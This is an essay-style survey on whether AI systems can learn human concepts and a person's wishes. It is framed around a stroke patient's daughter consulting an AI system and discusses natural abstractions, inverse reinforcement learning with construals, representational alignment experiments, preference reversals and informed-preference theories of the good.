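Wentworth and Lorell do not apply their conditions to people's wishes, so what follows is an extrapolation from their paper.

Let X₁ be everything the stroke patient said and did in her fifties, and X₂ everything she said and did in her sixties. Redundancy requires that either decade alone be enough to work out what she would want. This may be nearly true for broad wishes. If she hated depending on other people, she probably showed it in both decades, perhaps by refusing lifts and carrying her own shopping despite a bad hip. A single afternoon would reveal much less. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar point about a biased die, where treating 1,000 rolls as two groups of 500 gives a much better error bound than treating each roll separately.

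The decision in the hospital, however, is about a ventilator. Suppose she mentioned ventilators only once, at 66, after visiting her brother in intensive care. No one could recover that wish from anything in her fifties, so it fails the redundancy condition. An AI system could explain everything the two decades have in common and still have no variable from which the daughter could work out the answer.

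Redundancy also fails for the woman with dementia wherever her wishes changed. A latent that someone could recover from either period, before or after the change, would include only what stayed the same, and the theorem does not help decide which period should have authority.

The mediation condition requires her wishes to account for everything her fifties and sixties have in common, and they clearly don't. She took the bus in both decades because she had never learned to drive, and she had the same handwriting and the same bad hip. Someone who knew all her wishes could still learn things about her sixties from her fifties. A latent that did account for everything would be closer to "what she is like", and would cover her habits, beliefs and body as well as her wishes.

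This second failure is less serious than the first, since "heads-heavy" doesn't mediate either and still translates. If the daughter's concept of her mother's independence is recoverable from any long stretch of her mother's life, and the system's latent mediates, then the concept is a function of that latent. But the system needn't store independence as a separate item, and might have it mixed up with income and habit.

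So the patient's general character comes fairly close to meeting the conditions, but her wish about this particular treatment probably doesn't. The daughter and the system both have to infer the wish from the character, and they could infer it differently even if they had exactly the same understanding of the patient's character.

### What the mathematics leaves open

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents do not always exist. An exact one exists only if the two observations always agree on some quantity that accounts for all the dependence between them. The theorem guarantees translation for natural latents but does not show that "harm" or "consent" is a natural latent. It also assumes that the two learners make the same predictions about the observations and can agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂.

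Where natural latents exist, Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to use them. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observations, so a system that can pass along only a limited amount of information will tend to settle on it. It is also the largest variable that each observation reveals on its own, which suits a system that must not depend on any single input. They offer these as intuitive reasons and have not proved that learners will behave this way.

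Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, had already pointed out this gap in Wentworth's earlier work. They separated the claim that many learners acquire similar abstractions from the claim that particular mathematics describes those abstractions. The theorems at the time concerned the mathematics, and none implied that learners would converge. They thought readers should judge convergence mostly on other evidence.

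No theorem showed that natural abstractions are distinct from one another, either. A rotating gear, for example, has a speed and a temperature. One learner might track the two separately, while two others track slightly different weighted sums of them. The hypothesis holds only if the world offers a limited set of separate concepts, rather than a continuum along which learners could end up scattered. Similarly, if "consent" shades gradually into "did not object", a machine could learn a neighbouring concept that matches the human one except when someone is too frightened to speak.

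They also criticize the mathematics for dealing with information and ignoring how a system encodes it. Cryptographers know of functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even though the output contains all the information in the input. Similarly, the 2025 theorem guarantees that Alice's concept is a function of Bob's, but that function could be too hard for anyone to compute. An engineer who knew that a hospital system's internal state determined the patient's wishes might still be unable to work out those wishes from it.

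Chan, Lang and Jenner also showed that redundancy depends on the choice of variables. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, their positions contain redundant information, because the position of one reveals the side of the other. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, which removes the redundancy. Dividing a patient's life into decades is also only one choice of variables. If X₁ were the daughter's memories of the patient and X₂ were the patient's letters, the remark about ventilators might appear in both, and the patient's wish would come much closer to meeting the redundancy condition.

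The 2025 paper does address one of their complaints. Earlier theorems described what information survives at an infinite distance, but most useful concepts matter only at moderate distances. The speed of a gear, for example, matters to someone a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy. The 2025 paper's theorem needs only two observations and allows for error.

The three also worried that Wentworth had run no major experiment almost two years after announcing a project to test the hypothesis, which he regards as mainly an empirical claim. They still considered the question important because they thought the difficulty of alignment depends heavily on whether learners converge. One of them later wrote that he stood by the criticisms, although he and Wentworth had not seemed to disagree very much in discussion.

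### Whether agreement comes from the world or from the learners

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Alfred Harwood (2024) accepts that different systems sometimes learn the same concepts, but argues that this happens almost entirely because the systems are alike and that the world contributes little. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", however long it watches the same scene as a system with a colour camera. Similarly, someone who has never come across a laptop won't have the concept of one.

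To show that constraints and goals matter as well, he describes a game played on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels. A player moves a cursor around the grid and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. At the end, the player scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory could play perfectly from a list of instructions for each of the 36 pixels, without any general concepts. If training penalised long programs, the program would probably come to use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half".

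Harwood then changes only the goal. A second player scores points for white pixels around the outer rim and black ones in the inner four-by-four square, so it needs the concepts "rim" and "middle" rather than "top half". Harwood concludes that convergence requires similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals. With that many conditions, he says, the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

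Replying under Harwood's post, Wentworth agreed only that learners need similar surroundings. He thinks different senses slow convergence, but capable learners overcome the difference, as people did when they developed concepts of infrared and radio waves. He denied that learners need similar constraints or goals, and said that a failure to converge across different goals would be among the clearest refutations of his hypothesis, provided the goals reward general-purpose ability and the system acquires it. Weaker or more specialised systems may use only some of the natural abstractions. A system can also do without them, but only by using enormous amounts of computation or by getting things wrong.

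The pixel game doesn't meet this proviso, because a program that only flips pixels has no general-purpose ability. But the proviso makes the hypothesis harder to test, since a defender can always dismiss a system that failed to converge as not capable enough. Harwood similarly complained that people kept agreeing with him that many systems don't share abstractions, but then didn't count this against the hypothesis.

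Another commenter put both players on the same board. The first player now has to predict what the second will do, so it has reason to learn "rim" and "middle" even though its own score doesn't depend on them. Harwood's honeybee example suggests how he might respond. People can learn what a bee's dance means, but he would not call that natural convergence, since it took years of study by people who cared about bees.

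If Bushnaq is right that an efficient model of people includes what they want, an AI system in a hospital has a reason to learn human concepts, like a player who shares a board with others. But that reason comes from the people around it, and Harwood could fairly say that this is much weaker than the claim that the world has fixed the concepts for everyone.

### The objection from physics

Temperature is about the most favourable example for the hypothesis, but there are doubts even about temperature. To define the entropy of a gas (roughly, how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with its overall state), physicists sort the possible arrangements into cells, and the motion of the molecules doesn't determine how large the cells should be. Temperature also doesn't correspond to a single microscopic property. In an ordinary gas it reflects the molecules' average energy of motion, but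 radiation, which contains no molecules, also has a temperature.

The difficulty extends to the rest of physics, which consists of theories that each work at their own scale and don't always join smoothly. For example, a theory that treats light as rays predicts infinite brightness where the rays come to a focus, but real light forms a pattern of fringes there. Physicists need the wave theory to explain the fringes and the ray theory to explain the pattern's overall shape. If no single description suits every scale, then learners that work at different scales may have no common set of concepts to converge on.

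Wentworth replies that the summary of a gas is a property of the gas. Collisions between molecules soon wipe out everything useful for prediction except the energy, the number of particles and the volume, so a human, an alien and a superintelligence would all be left with the same few quantities. This seems a good answer to the point about cells, because what anyone can predict about the gas doesn't depend on how physicists define its entropy. It helps less with "dignity", since nobody has identified a process that wipes out everything about a person except a few such quantities.

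The physics also suggests a more ordinary explanation for the agreement among today's AI systems. They learn from text and photographs that people made, about things that people found interesting, and the cameras mostly record light that human eyes can see. Systems that learn from the same record should form similar concepts, whether or not those concepts reflect a deeper structure in the world. A system trained only on protein folding might form concepts with no everyday counterpart. This explanation conflicts with the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that AI models are converging on a single model of reality. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) also challenges the idea that all sufficiently capable systems will converge on one model.

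It may not matter to the daughter which explanation is right. She needs a system that understands "what she would want" as people do, and a system could learn this from the human record without discovering anything about the basic structure of reality. But if the agreement comes from the human record, it depends on how engineers train their systems. A system that learned mostly from simulations or its own experiments might lack it.

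## The view that human concepts can be learned from people

A concept can be worth learning just because people use it. The seven-day week is a human convention, but a system that predicts how busy a hospital clinic will be has to keep track of the day of the week, because the people who book the appointments do.

On this view, it matters less whether "harm" or "consent" is natural in Wentworth's sense. Supporters still have to explain how a system would learn such a concept from people, and whether anyone could then use it.

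### Copying how brains form concepts

In *Concept Learning for Safe Autonomous AI* (2015), Sotala proposed a way to give a machine concepts such as well-being and rights without defining them. He reviewed evidence that the human brain generates its concepts with a fairly small set of rules and mechanisms. He argued that a machine built to form concepts by similar rules might learn similar concepts.

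One reader of the draft was puzzled that Sotala called these concepts impossible to define rigorously and then asked for an accurate way to specify them. Another replied that you can teach someone about the moon by describing it precisely, or by pointing at it and saying "that thing". Sotala explained that he used "specify" broadly, to include building a system that could learn the concept for itself. Pointing has the weakness that Quine described, but Sotala hoped that a machine with mechanisms like people's would pick out the same things people do.

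The final abstract, which MIRI published, lists four obstacles. Human thought is embodied, so a system without lungs might form a poor concept of "breathless" even if it grouped cases by the same rules as a brain. Evolution has also left vestiges in human thinking that a cleanly designed system would lack. Concepts are also social, in that what counts as consent depends on what other people accept as consent, and an engineer who copied one brain perfectly would still have to put the copy among people. Sotala's draft called these three "complications", but he dropped the word after a reader argued that they were core problems. The fourth obstacle is that someone has to compare the machine's concepts with human ones to find out whether the method has worked.

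In *Concept Safety*, Sotala (2015) suggested building a comparison with human concepts into an AI system's training. A program would first learn to identify which concept a person has in mind from recordings of brain activity. Engineers could then train the AI system so that the same program also correctly identifies concepts in the system's internal state. Jacob Cannell, a commenter, thought that much of the similarity would arise without such training. He argued that for any given data, goal and limits on computing power, there is one best way to organise the data, and that learners will become more alike as they approach it.

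Sotala replied that this would need two further assumptions: that the same organisation is best for both brain cells and digital computers, and that evolution came close to finding it. He thought the second assumption held for some tasks, such as combining sight and touch to judge an object, which people do almost optimally. He expected the brain's methods to be poor for tasks as recent as abstract mathematics. If people also form the concept of consent by a makeshift method, a better-organised learner might not form the same concept, and engineers would have a reason to copy the human method.

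*AI Researcher Kaj Sotala* (Kumar, 2016) describes a follow-up project, recommended for a $20,000 grant, on whether AI systems could learn concepts the way people do. Since then, the systems that handle words such as "well-being" most fluently have been language models, which engineers trained to predict an enormous amount of human writing rather than designed to copy the brain's mechanisms in detail. The case that such systems will acquire human concepts therefore rests more on how useful those concepts are for prediction than on similar mechanisms.

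### Ideals that people fail to live up to

Bushnaq argues that an efficient model of people would include what they want, but people often don't pursue what they claim to value. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* called this gap a key reason why the idea of aligning a machine with human values is incoherent.

Bushnaq answered that a capable predictor would also represent the values people profess. People use these values to model themselves, and how they see themselves affects what they do. For example, a man might say his family comes first but work every weekend. A system that tracked only his hours would correctly predict another Saturday at the office. It would be less likely to predict the expensive present he buys on the way home, or how angry he gets when his brother calls him a workaholic. His ideal of putting family first helps explain both.

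Bushnaq supports his more tentative claim, about what people would want after further thought, with the example of his cousin. As he watches the cousin grow up, he finds it useful to have some idea of what the cousin will care about when older. Those later concerns are close to an informed preference, and this part of the argument matters most for the stroke patient.

As Bushnaq stresses, the argument explains why a system would represent what people want, but not why it would want the same things. He thinks the representation would still help, because researchers who learned to read the system's internal state could look for it. The commenter accepted that a superintelligent system would understand all this, but he doubted that even one person's stated wishes, or the wishes that person would endorse on reflection, are coherent enough to extend to very unfamiliar circumstances.

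### Alice and the unlocked buildings

A predictor can also go wrong by assuming that people see what it sees. Someone standing in a bicycle lane has probably not noticed the lane, but an observer who assumed she had might conclude that she wants to be hit by a bicycle. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to criticise inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that use people's actions to infer what they want. People plan with a construal, a simplified picture of their situation that leaves things out to save effort. Nearly all of these methods instead assume that people plan with an accurate picture, though perhaps with some random error in their planning.

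Their main example concerns Alice, who wants a cup of coffee. She much prefers a family bakery to a fast-food restaurant, and will go any distance to the bakery if she thinks she can get there. The bakery is in a closed courtyard. She could reach it by cutting through an unlocked building, but she doesn't know that any of the buildings are unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows will infer that she prefers fast food.

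In the standard method, the observer starts with a prior probability for each thing Alice might want, then updates it on her path:

P(R | path) ∝ P(path | R, T) × P(R).

Here R (for reward) is how much each destination is worth to her, and T describes what really happens when someone tries each action, such as walking into an unlocked building. Rane and colleagues replace T with T̃, her construal, and infer it together with R:

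P(R, T̃ | path) ∝ P(path | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃).

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that when Alice thinks she can reach both places, she goes to the one she likes less 5% of the time. The observer starts with no idea which place she prefers or whether she knows about the buildings, then watches her make three trips in different parts of the city. On one trip the bakery is open to the street, and she goes there. On the other two it is inside a courtyard, and she buys fast food.

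The standard method counts two trips for fast food and one for the bakery. If Alice preferred the bakery and could always reach it, the three trips would have a probability of 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05. If she preferred fast food, the probability would be 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95, which is 19 times higher, so the observer wrongly becomes 95% confident that she prefers fast food. The joint method compares four explanations. If Alice prefers the bakery and doesn't know about the buildings, the two courtyard trips are certain to end in fast food, so the probability of all three trips is 0.95. The probabilities under the other three explanations add up to less than 0.1, so the observer is now about 91% confident that she prefers the bakery.

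Most of the evidence about her preference comes from the trip on which the bakery was open to the street. From one courtyard trip alone, the joint method would give the bakery a probability of about 35%, because a person who likes fast food and a person who doesn't know about the building behave the same way. The method avoids false confidence in that case, but it can't identify her preference until she is in a situation where the two explanations predict different behavior.

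### How much a wrong construal can cost

Rane and colleagues also give a limit on the damage. It compares how well two machines would do on the real task after learning from the same person, one allowing for her construal and the other assuming that she sees the situation accurately. The difference between them is at most

γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × mismatch.

The discount γ is the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay, so at 0.9 a reward one step away is worth 90% of an immediate one. R_max is the largest reward available in one step. To find the mismatch, take each action and add up the gaps between the real probability of each outcome and the probability her construal predicts. The mismatch is the largest of these totals. If a door opens 90% of the time and she thinks it opens 95% of the time, she is off by 0.05 on its opening and 0.05 on its staying shut, for a mismatch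 of 0.1.

With a discount of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this small mistake about a door gives a limit of 0.9 × 1 / 0.01 × 0.1 = 9. The highest possible total discounted reward is 10, so ignoring the construal could lose up to nine-tenths of it. With a discount of 0.5, where the distant future hardly counts, the limit is 0.2 out of a possible 2. Mistakes about how the world works matter more when planning far ahead, because each step of a long plan can go wrong.

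But the formula gives only an upper limit on the loss, and the loss in an ordinary task may be far lower. The limit can also be too high to be informative. For example, Alice is certain that she can't walk through a building when in fact she certainly can, which is the largest possible mismatch, 2. The formula then gives a limit of 180, although nobody could lose more than 10.

Simulations are more informative about cases like hers. Rane and colleagues built three mazes, each with a pink goal, a yellow goal and square blocks as obstacles. Some blocks had notches, lighter squares that a walker could pass through. The simulated walkers preferred either pink or yellow, and either used the notches or treated every block as solid. The difficult case was a walker who preferred pink but ignored the notches, and so could reach the pink goal in only one maze. The standard method confidently inferred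 that this walker preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred pink. When the walkers used the notches, the two methods did about equally well.

They then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker had realised that notches were passable, and whether the walker preferred pink. In the difficult case, 70% got the preference right, compared with 98 or 99% in the other three. People's answers correlated more closely with those of the joint method (0.97) than with those of the standard one (0.76), but these correlations appear to rest on only four points, one for each kind of walker, so the 70% is the more useful result. The instructions also helped participants, by telling them that some walkers might overlook the notches and would always take their preferred goal if they thought they could reach it. Participants could use the idea of a construal once they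 had been given it, although 30% still got the preference wrong in the difficult case.

The designers also made the joint method's task easier by including only the one misconception they knew mattered. Rane and colleagues accept that real situations have countless features a person might overlook, and that a hand-written list of construals would clearly be insufficient.

The method gives the stroke patient's daughter a way to use her mother's past choices to infer what her mother would prefer if she were well informed. Suppose her mother once turned down a place at a rehabilitation clinic. A system that assumed she knew the facts would infer that she disliked such places. If her letters show that she thought the clinic would use up her daughter's savings, when her insurance would have paid, then her refusal is better evidence of concern for her daughter than of dislike for clinics. The system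 can keep what she cared about, correct her mistaken belief, and infer what she would have chosen.

A system that is allowed to attribute misunderstandings to people can also explain away almost any refusal as confusion, including one that the patient meant. Observing more of a person's behaviour won't always help, because behaviour alone provably does not determine preferences. In the bakery example, an observer could ask Alice whether she knew that the building was open. The patient can't answer, but her daughter may remember what she believed about the clinic.

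### Learners with more and less human-like similarity judgements

Alice's observer already has the concepts of a bakery and an unlocked building, but an AI system's concepts may group things differently than people's do. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested how much this difference matters when a system learns from feedback. They imagine a robot that steals candy and receives a mild rebuke. Its owner hopes that it will also avoid worse acts of the same kind without having to try them. Whether it does depends on which acts its concepts group with stealing candy.

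A simple case shows the mathematics. A learner knows the moral scores y₁ and y₂ of two actions and has to guess the score of a third. If the new action is equally similar to both, with similarity c, and the two known actions have similarity d to each other, then a standard statistical method (Gaussian process regression) predicts

c × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + d).

If both known actions score −2 on a scale from −3 to 3, with c = 0.6 and d = 0.5, the prediction is −1.6, so the learner treats the new action as fairly bad. If the learner wrongly puts c at 0.2, the prediction rises to about −0.5, and it may well try the action. An equally large mistake about d, putting it at 0.1, moves the prediction only to about −2.2. Wynn and colleagues argue that, in general, misjudging how a new case relates to familiar ones does more harm than misjudging how the familiar ones relate to each other.

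They first tested this with artificial data, in more than 2,300 runs. The more they scrambled a learner's similarity judgements, the more immoral actions it took. The correlation between immoral actions and agreement with the correct similarities was between −0.70 and −0.80, depending on the type of learner. Below a certain level of agreement, a learner did worse than one that ignored similarity. But they had computed the correct similarities from the moral scores, so a learner with accurate similarities had been given much of the answer.

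The experiments with human data are a better test. Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office". They collected human ratings of how moral each action was, from 0 to 100, and of how similar the actions were to each other. They also obtained similarity judgements from 16 embedding models, which turn text into vectors, and from several versions of GPT. Each learner received one model's similarity judgements and could not change them. It made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions, with a score after each choice, and then chose among the other 25 without feedback.

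Learners whose similarity judgements were closer to human ones did better on these unfamiliar actions. This closeness had a correlation of 0.63 with the average moral score of the actions they chose, and −0.69 with the number of bad actions (those scoring below 50). As expected from the mathematics, the correlations were stronger (0.77 and −0.77) when Wynn and colleagues counted only the similarities between familiar and unfamiliar actions.

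The evidence that such learners are also safer while learning is weaker. For morality, learners with more human-like judgements chose slightly more bad actions while learning, with a correlation of 0.14. The same was true of compassion, integrity and loyalty, three of the nine other qualities on which people had rated the actions. For the other six, learners with more human-like judgements chose slightly fewer bad actions, with correlations between −0.12 and −0.20. Wynn and colleagues nevertheless describe their results as showing safer exploration in general.

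The contrast was much larger in a control experiment, where some learners received similarity judgements based only on the number of characters in each description. While learning morality, these learners chose a bad action 594 times in 1,000, compared with 38 times for learners with human similarity judgements. For fairness, the figures were 530 and 15. The learners that judged by length did better at finding long descriptions, so human similarity judgements are not better for every task. But hardly any real system would group actions by the length of their descriptions, and we can learn little from this contrast about the difference between a good language model and a slightly better one.

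Difficulty was the only one of the ten qualities for which more human-like similarity judgements gave no advantage in predicting how people would rate unfamiliar actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect that this is because difficulty depends on each person's abilities. The result fits Yudkowsky's expectation that mind-dependent concepts will be harder to share. It also fits the simpler explanation that 20 raters with different abilities have no single notion of difficulty to learn.

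That second explanation points to a limit of the whole experiment. Wynn and colleagues present it as a model of personalisation, in which a system adapts to one user, but the scores were averages over 20 English-speaking internet users in the US. The learners therefore learned a group's opinion of 50 actions, all adapted from one category in a collection of moral scenarios. They also received an almost exact score after every choice, which no patient or daughter could provide.

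When Wynn and colleagues gave nine language models the task in plain text, most averaged less than one immoral choice over the learning phase, and the worst averaged about three. The correlations between representational alignment (how far the models agreed with people about which actions are alike) and both reward and immoral choices shrank, to 0.1 and −0.16 respectively. Wynn and colleagues attribute these results to the models' earlier training on human preferences, which left them little to learn from the task. Testing whether human-like similarity judgements still help such models would require harder cases. Other researchers have trained vision models directly on human similarity judgements.

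### Words that two parties don't yet share

Feedback is easier to give when both parties have a word for the concept, but sometimes no such word exists. Been Kim, a machine-learning researcher, uses the example of *jeong*, a Korean word with no exact English equivalent for a kind of attachment that builds up between people over time. A foreigner in Seoul can still learn the concept by applying it to cases and noting when people object. It might fit his landlady of ten years, even if he has never much liked her, but not a charming stranger.

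A system and its users could do the same with a word they invent. Suppose the hospital's system keeps treating "comfortable" as "free of pain", so it recommends sedation when the stroke patient's family wants her awake. Rather than explain this again at every decision, they could coin a word for "in no serious pain and awake enough to know who is in the room", correct the system on a few cases, and then use the word in instructions. The word has to be general enough to reuse and precise enough to rule out the sedation.

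The meaning of such a word may change. Cannell proposed connecting an AI system to a language network that would put its internal states into sentences, so that people could read its thoughts. Sotala pointed out that the system's model of the world would keep changing, so engineers would have to keep retraining the network without knowing for certain what the new concepts meant. Cannell suggested training the two together, so that the system learned to communicate better as its concepts changed. The family would similarly need to test their word on new cases from time to time.

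### Whether a good predictor has a concept that anyone can use

This view assumes that a system that predicts people well will have something like their concepts, in a form that feedback or instructions can target. Wentworth's particle simulator was an extreme counterexample, but an ordinary system could have the same fault if it predicted people from a collection of separate regularities. In a related criticism, Sotala told the Future of Life Institute that utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome by how much someone prefers it, describe what people choose but not what causes those choices. A system might learn that passengers prefer to save money and still fail to predict when something else will matter more to them.

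One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* explained why training might not remove the fault. Engineers can only reward outputs that match what a person says, and hope that the system learns to produce them by modelling her. They can't point to her inside the system's model of the world and tell the system to defer to her. When nobody is checking its actions, the system relies on whatever stand-in for her it learned.

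Dukakis thought this sounded like the familiar problem of a system that fails on new data. Engineers already deal with that by testing the system on held-back data and adjusting it if it does badly. He also asked whether the commenter meant that the system might be unable to represent human values at all, or that it might represent them along with many unsatisfactory versions, leaving engineers with no good way to find the right one. Bushnaq's argument bears only on the first difficulty, because a system can predict people better by representing what they say they want, what they do, and what others expect of them, as well as what they would want on reflection.

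Tests on held-back data can help distinguish these versions, but only if the data include cases where they disagree. An observer who wrongly thinks that Alice likes fast food will keep predicting her choices correctly as long as every bakery is in a closed courtyard and nobody tells Alice about the buildings. Similarly, a hospital system that had learned only what the daughter approves of would pass every test based on decisions where she and her mother agreed. A better test would use decisions where they disagreed, such as when the mother sold the house against her daughter's advice.

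## The view that there is often no single concept to share

A test based on the sale of the house works because the mother's own decision is the right answer. She never made a decision about years on a ventilator, so there may be no right answer for the daughter or the AI system to find. If there isn't one, a more capable system would do no better than a less capable one.

### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

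When a doctor asks a patient what she prefers, both usually assume she already has a preference to report. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) found evidence against this assumption by asking people about pairs of bets. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the two bets are worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94.

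In the first experiment, 173 students said which bet they would play from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. If both answers came from the same preference, students should have asked more for the bets they had chosen. Instead, 127 of them (73%) asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

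Indifference doesn't explain this, because students reported equally strong preferences whether or not their prices later contradicted their choices. Carelessness doesn't explain it either, because Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that random slips would have made the two kinds of contradiction about equally common. Students chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in only 3.1%.

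They think people who have to name a price start from the amount they could win and then lower it to allow for the risks, but not by enough. On average, students asked for $3.56 more than the long shots were worth and 7 cents less than the safe bets were worth. When people choose between two bets, they can compare them feature by feature, and the size of the prize matters less. In a second experiment, with 49 pairs, a bigger prize on the long shot raised its price relative to the safe bet's but had no effect on choices. A bigger possible loss made students more likely to choose the safe bet but had no effect on prices. Reversals were less common in that experiment, where students named the most they would pay to play a bet rather than the least they would sell it for.

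Lichtenstein and Slovic then had 14 students play for real money, with a roulette wheel. Each student answered every question three times, and the experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers before the final round. Eleven of the 14 still made reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic also published part of an interview with a student who had chosen the safe bet over the long shot all three times, but had priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. He said he was satisfied with his answers. Their later study, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

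The experimenters interviewed 11 of the 14 students and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. For those who held out, the experimenter described a way to exploit them. He would sell a student the long shot at the student's own price, then let the student swap it for the safe bet, which the student preferred. He would then buy the safe bet back at the student's lower price. The experimenter would have both bets again, plus some of the student's points, and could start over. Three more then gave in, but two insisted that their original answers expressed how they really felt.

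The experiments don't rule out that the students had a stable preference all along and that naming a price distorted it. This fits the students who quickly changed their answers. But a student who changes an answer to be consistent may be forming a preference at that moment, and his wish to be consistent doesn't show which of his earlier answers was right. Psychologists who say that people "construct" preferences mean that people often work them out when asked, by a method that depends on the question.

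Suppose the stroke patient had once compared an operation that would give her a one-in-ten chance of speaking again with a course of therapy that would almost certainly let her signal yes and no. If her doctor had told her to choose, she might have chosen the therapy. If he had asked how many months of life she would give up for each, she might have named a higher number for the operation. Her notes would contain only her answer to the question he asked, and the daughter and the AI system could easily mistake it for a settled wish.

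### The same conduct from opposite wishes

Someone whose behaviour is perfectly consistent presents a different problem. The method that inferred Alice's taste for the bakery allowed for one particular mistake, her belief that the buildings were locked. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without knowing beforehand what kinds of mistakes a person makes. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value to her of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all her biases and errors. Her policy π is what she does in every situation, so

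p(R) = π.

Even an observer who knows the policy π completely has only one equation for two unknowns, the reward function R and the planner that turns R into behaviour. For any R, some planner produces exactly the observed behaviour.

One example is a poker player who must call or fold. She has three kings and two tens, a hand that loses only if her opponent holds the other two tens. She calls. She may want to win money and think he is unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident betting that he does hold them. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

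Other explanations are cruder, but they fit her behaviour just as well:

| Value to her of calling | Value to her of folding | How she decides | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the better option | Calls |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the worse option | Calls |
| 0 | 0 | Calls, whatever the values | Calls |

Scientists often prefer the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the planner and the reward function. Any explanation that fits must reproduce everything the person does, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest one that only describes her behaviour. Explanations like those in the table add only a few lines to that program, so they are close to the simplest possible.

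A realistic explanation probably has to be longer, because it must specify the size of each of the person's biases. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for chocolate more than how much they will pay for wine, and the explanation would have to include that difference. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step but don't prove it. They have a firmer argument that every realistic explanation has a rival of about the same length with the opposite goal. One can reverse the sign of every value, then reverse the planner so that it pursues the opposite of whatever values it receives. The two changes cancel out and the behaviour stays the same. (The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could contrive one in which any chosen explanation is short.)

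Suppose the patient had refused a ventilator three times. This could mean that she didn't want it, or that she wanted it and always chose the opposite of what she wanted. Nobody would believe the second explanation, but further refusals couldn't count against it, because it predicts them too. A system that accepted it would recommend the ventilator.

People constantly interpret each other's behaviour and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share some "normative assumptions", not learned from observation, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. An observer might also look for the answer inside the person. If the poker player were a computer program, one could check whether it estimated its chances from the cards or from the opponent's manner. That check depends on the program's variables meaning what their names suggest, and a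 brain has no named variables.

The theorem shows that behaviour doesn't reveal what someone wants, but there could still be a fact about what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann come closer to denying such a fact when they discuss how people judge rationality. These judgements differ between cultures, and a person's judgement of her own values can change with the order of the questions. They conclude that any account of someone's wishes and errors also contains information about whoever produced it. The daughter might think her mother refused lifts out of pride, which got in the way of what her mother wanted, while the patient's sister might think independence was exactly what she wanted. They could agree about every lift she refused, and it isn't clear what further fact would settle their disagreement.

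### Which informed self should decide

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives an influential account of what is good for a person, based on informed preferences. He imagines giving an ordinary person, A, complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited imagination and faultless reasoning about how to achieve his ends, and calls the result A+. What is good for A depends on what A+ would want A to want, if A+ were about to find himself in A's position.

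Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Lonnie-Plus advises Lonnie instead of choosing for himself because their needs differ. For instance, Lonnie may badly need more information, but Lonnie-Plus has no use for it.

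Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives the example of a thirsty man who would no longer want to drink from a glass if he learned that it contained poison. His thirst and his desire to live are the same before and after he learns this. Hardly anyone disputes that, in simple cases like this, the informed wish should count for more. Difficulties arise when the information would change the person who receives it.

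Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, considers choices between a religious and a secular life, or between a life in business and one in the arts. What someone comes to value will depend on which life she chooses. In a review of the paper, Norlin (1995) uses the example of a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. To fully appreciate both, an adviser would have to change her personality so completely between them that she would have no settled character from which to prefer either.

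Rosati also argues that a person may have no reason to care what her informed self wants. Someone who freely points out her friends' faults may lack the empathy to feel how much it hurts them. Her informed self would need that empathy to understand the situation, and so might want her to stop. If she can't share that concern, the advice may mean as little to her as a chocolate lover's recommendations to someone who hates chocolate.

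Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach "unworkable". According to Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate, Sobel considers an informed self who compares possible lives by living them. If she remembers each life when she starts the next, she knows too much to experience it as the ordinary person would. If she forgets each one, she may reach different verdicts at different times, and someone has to decide how to combine them. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's further point that the limits full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

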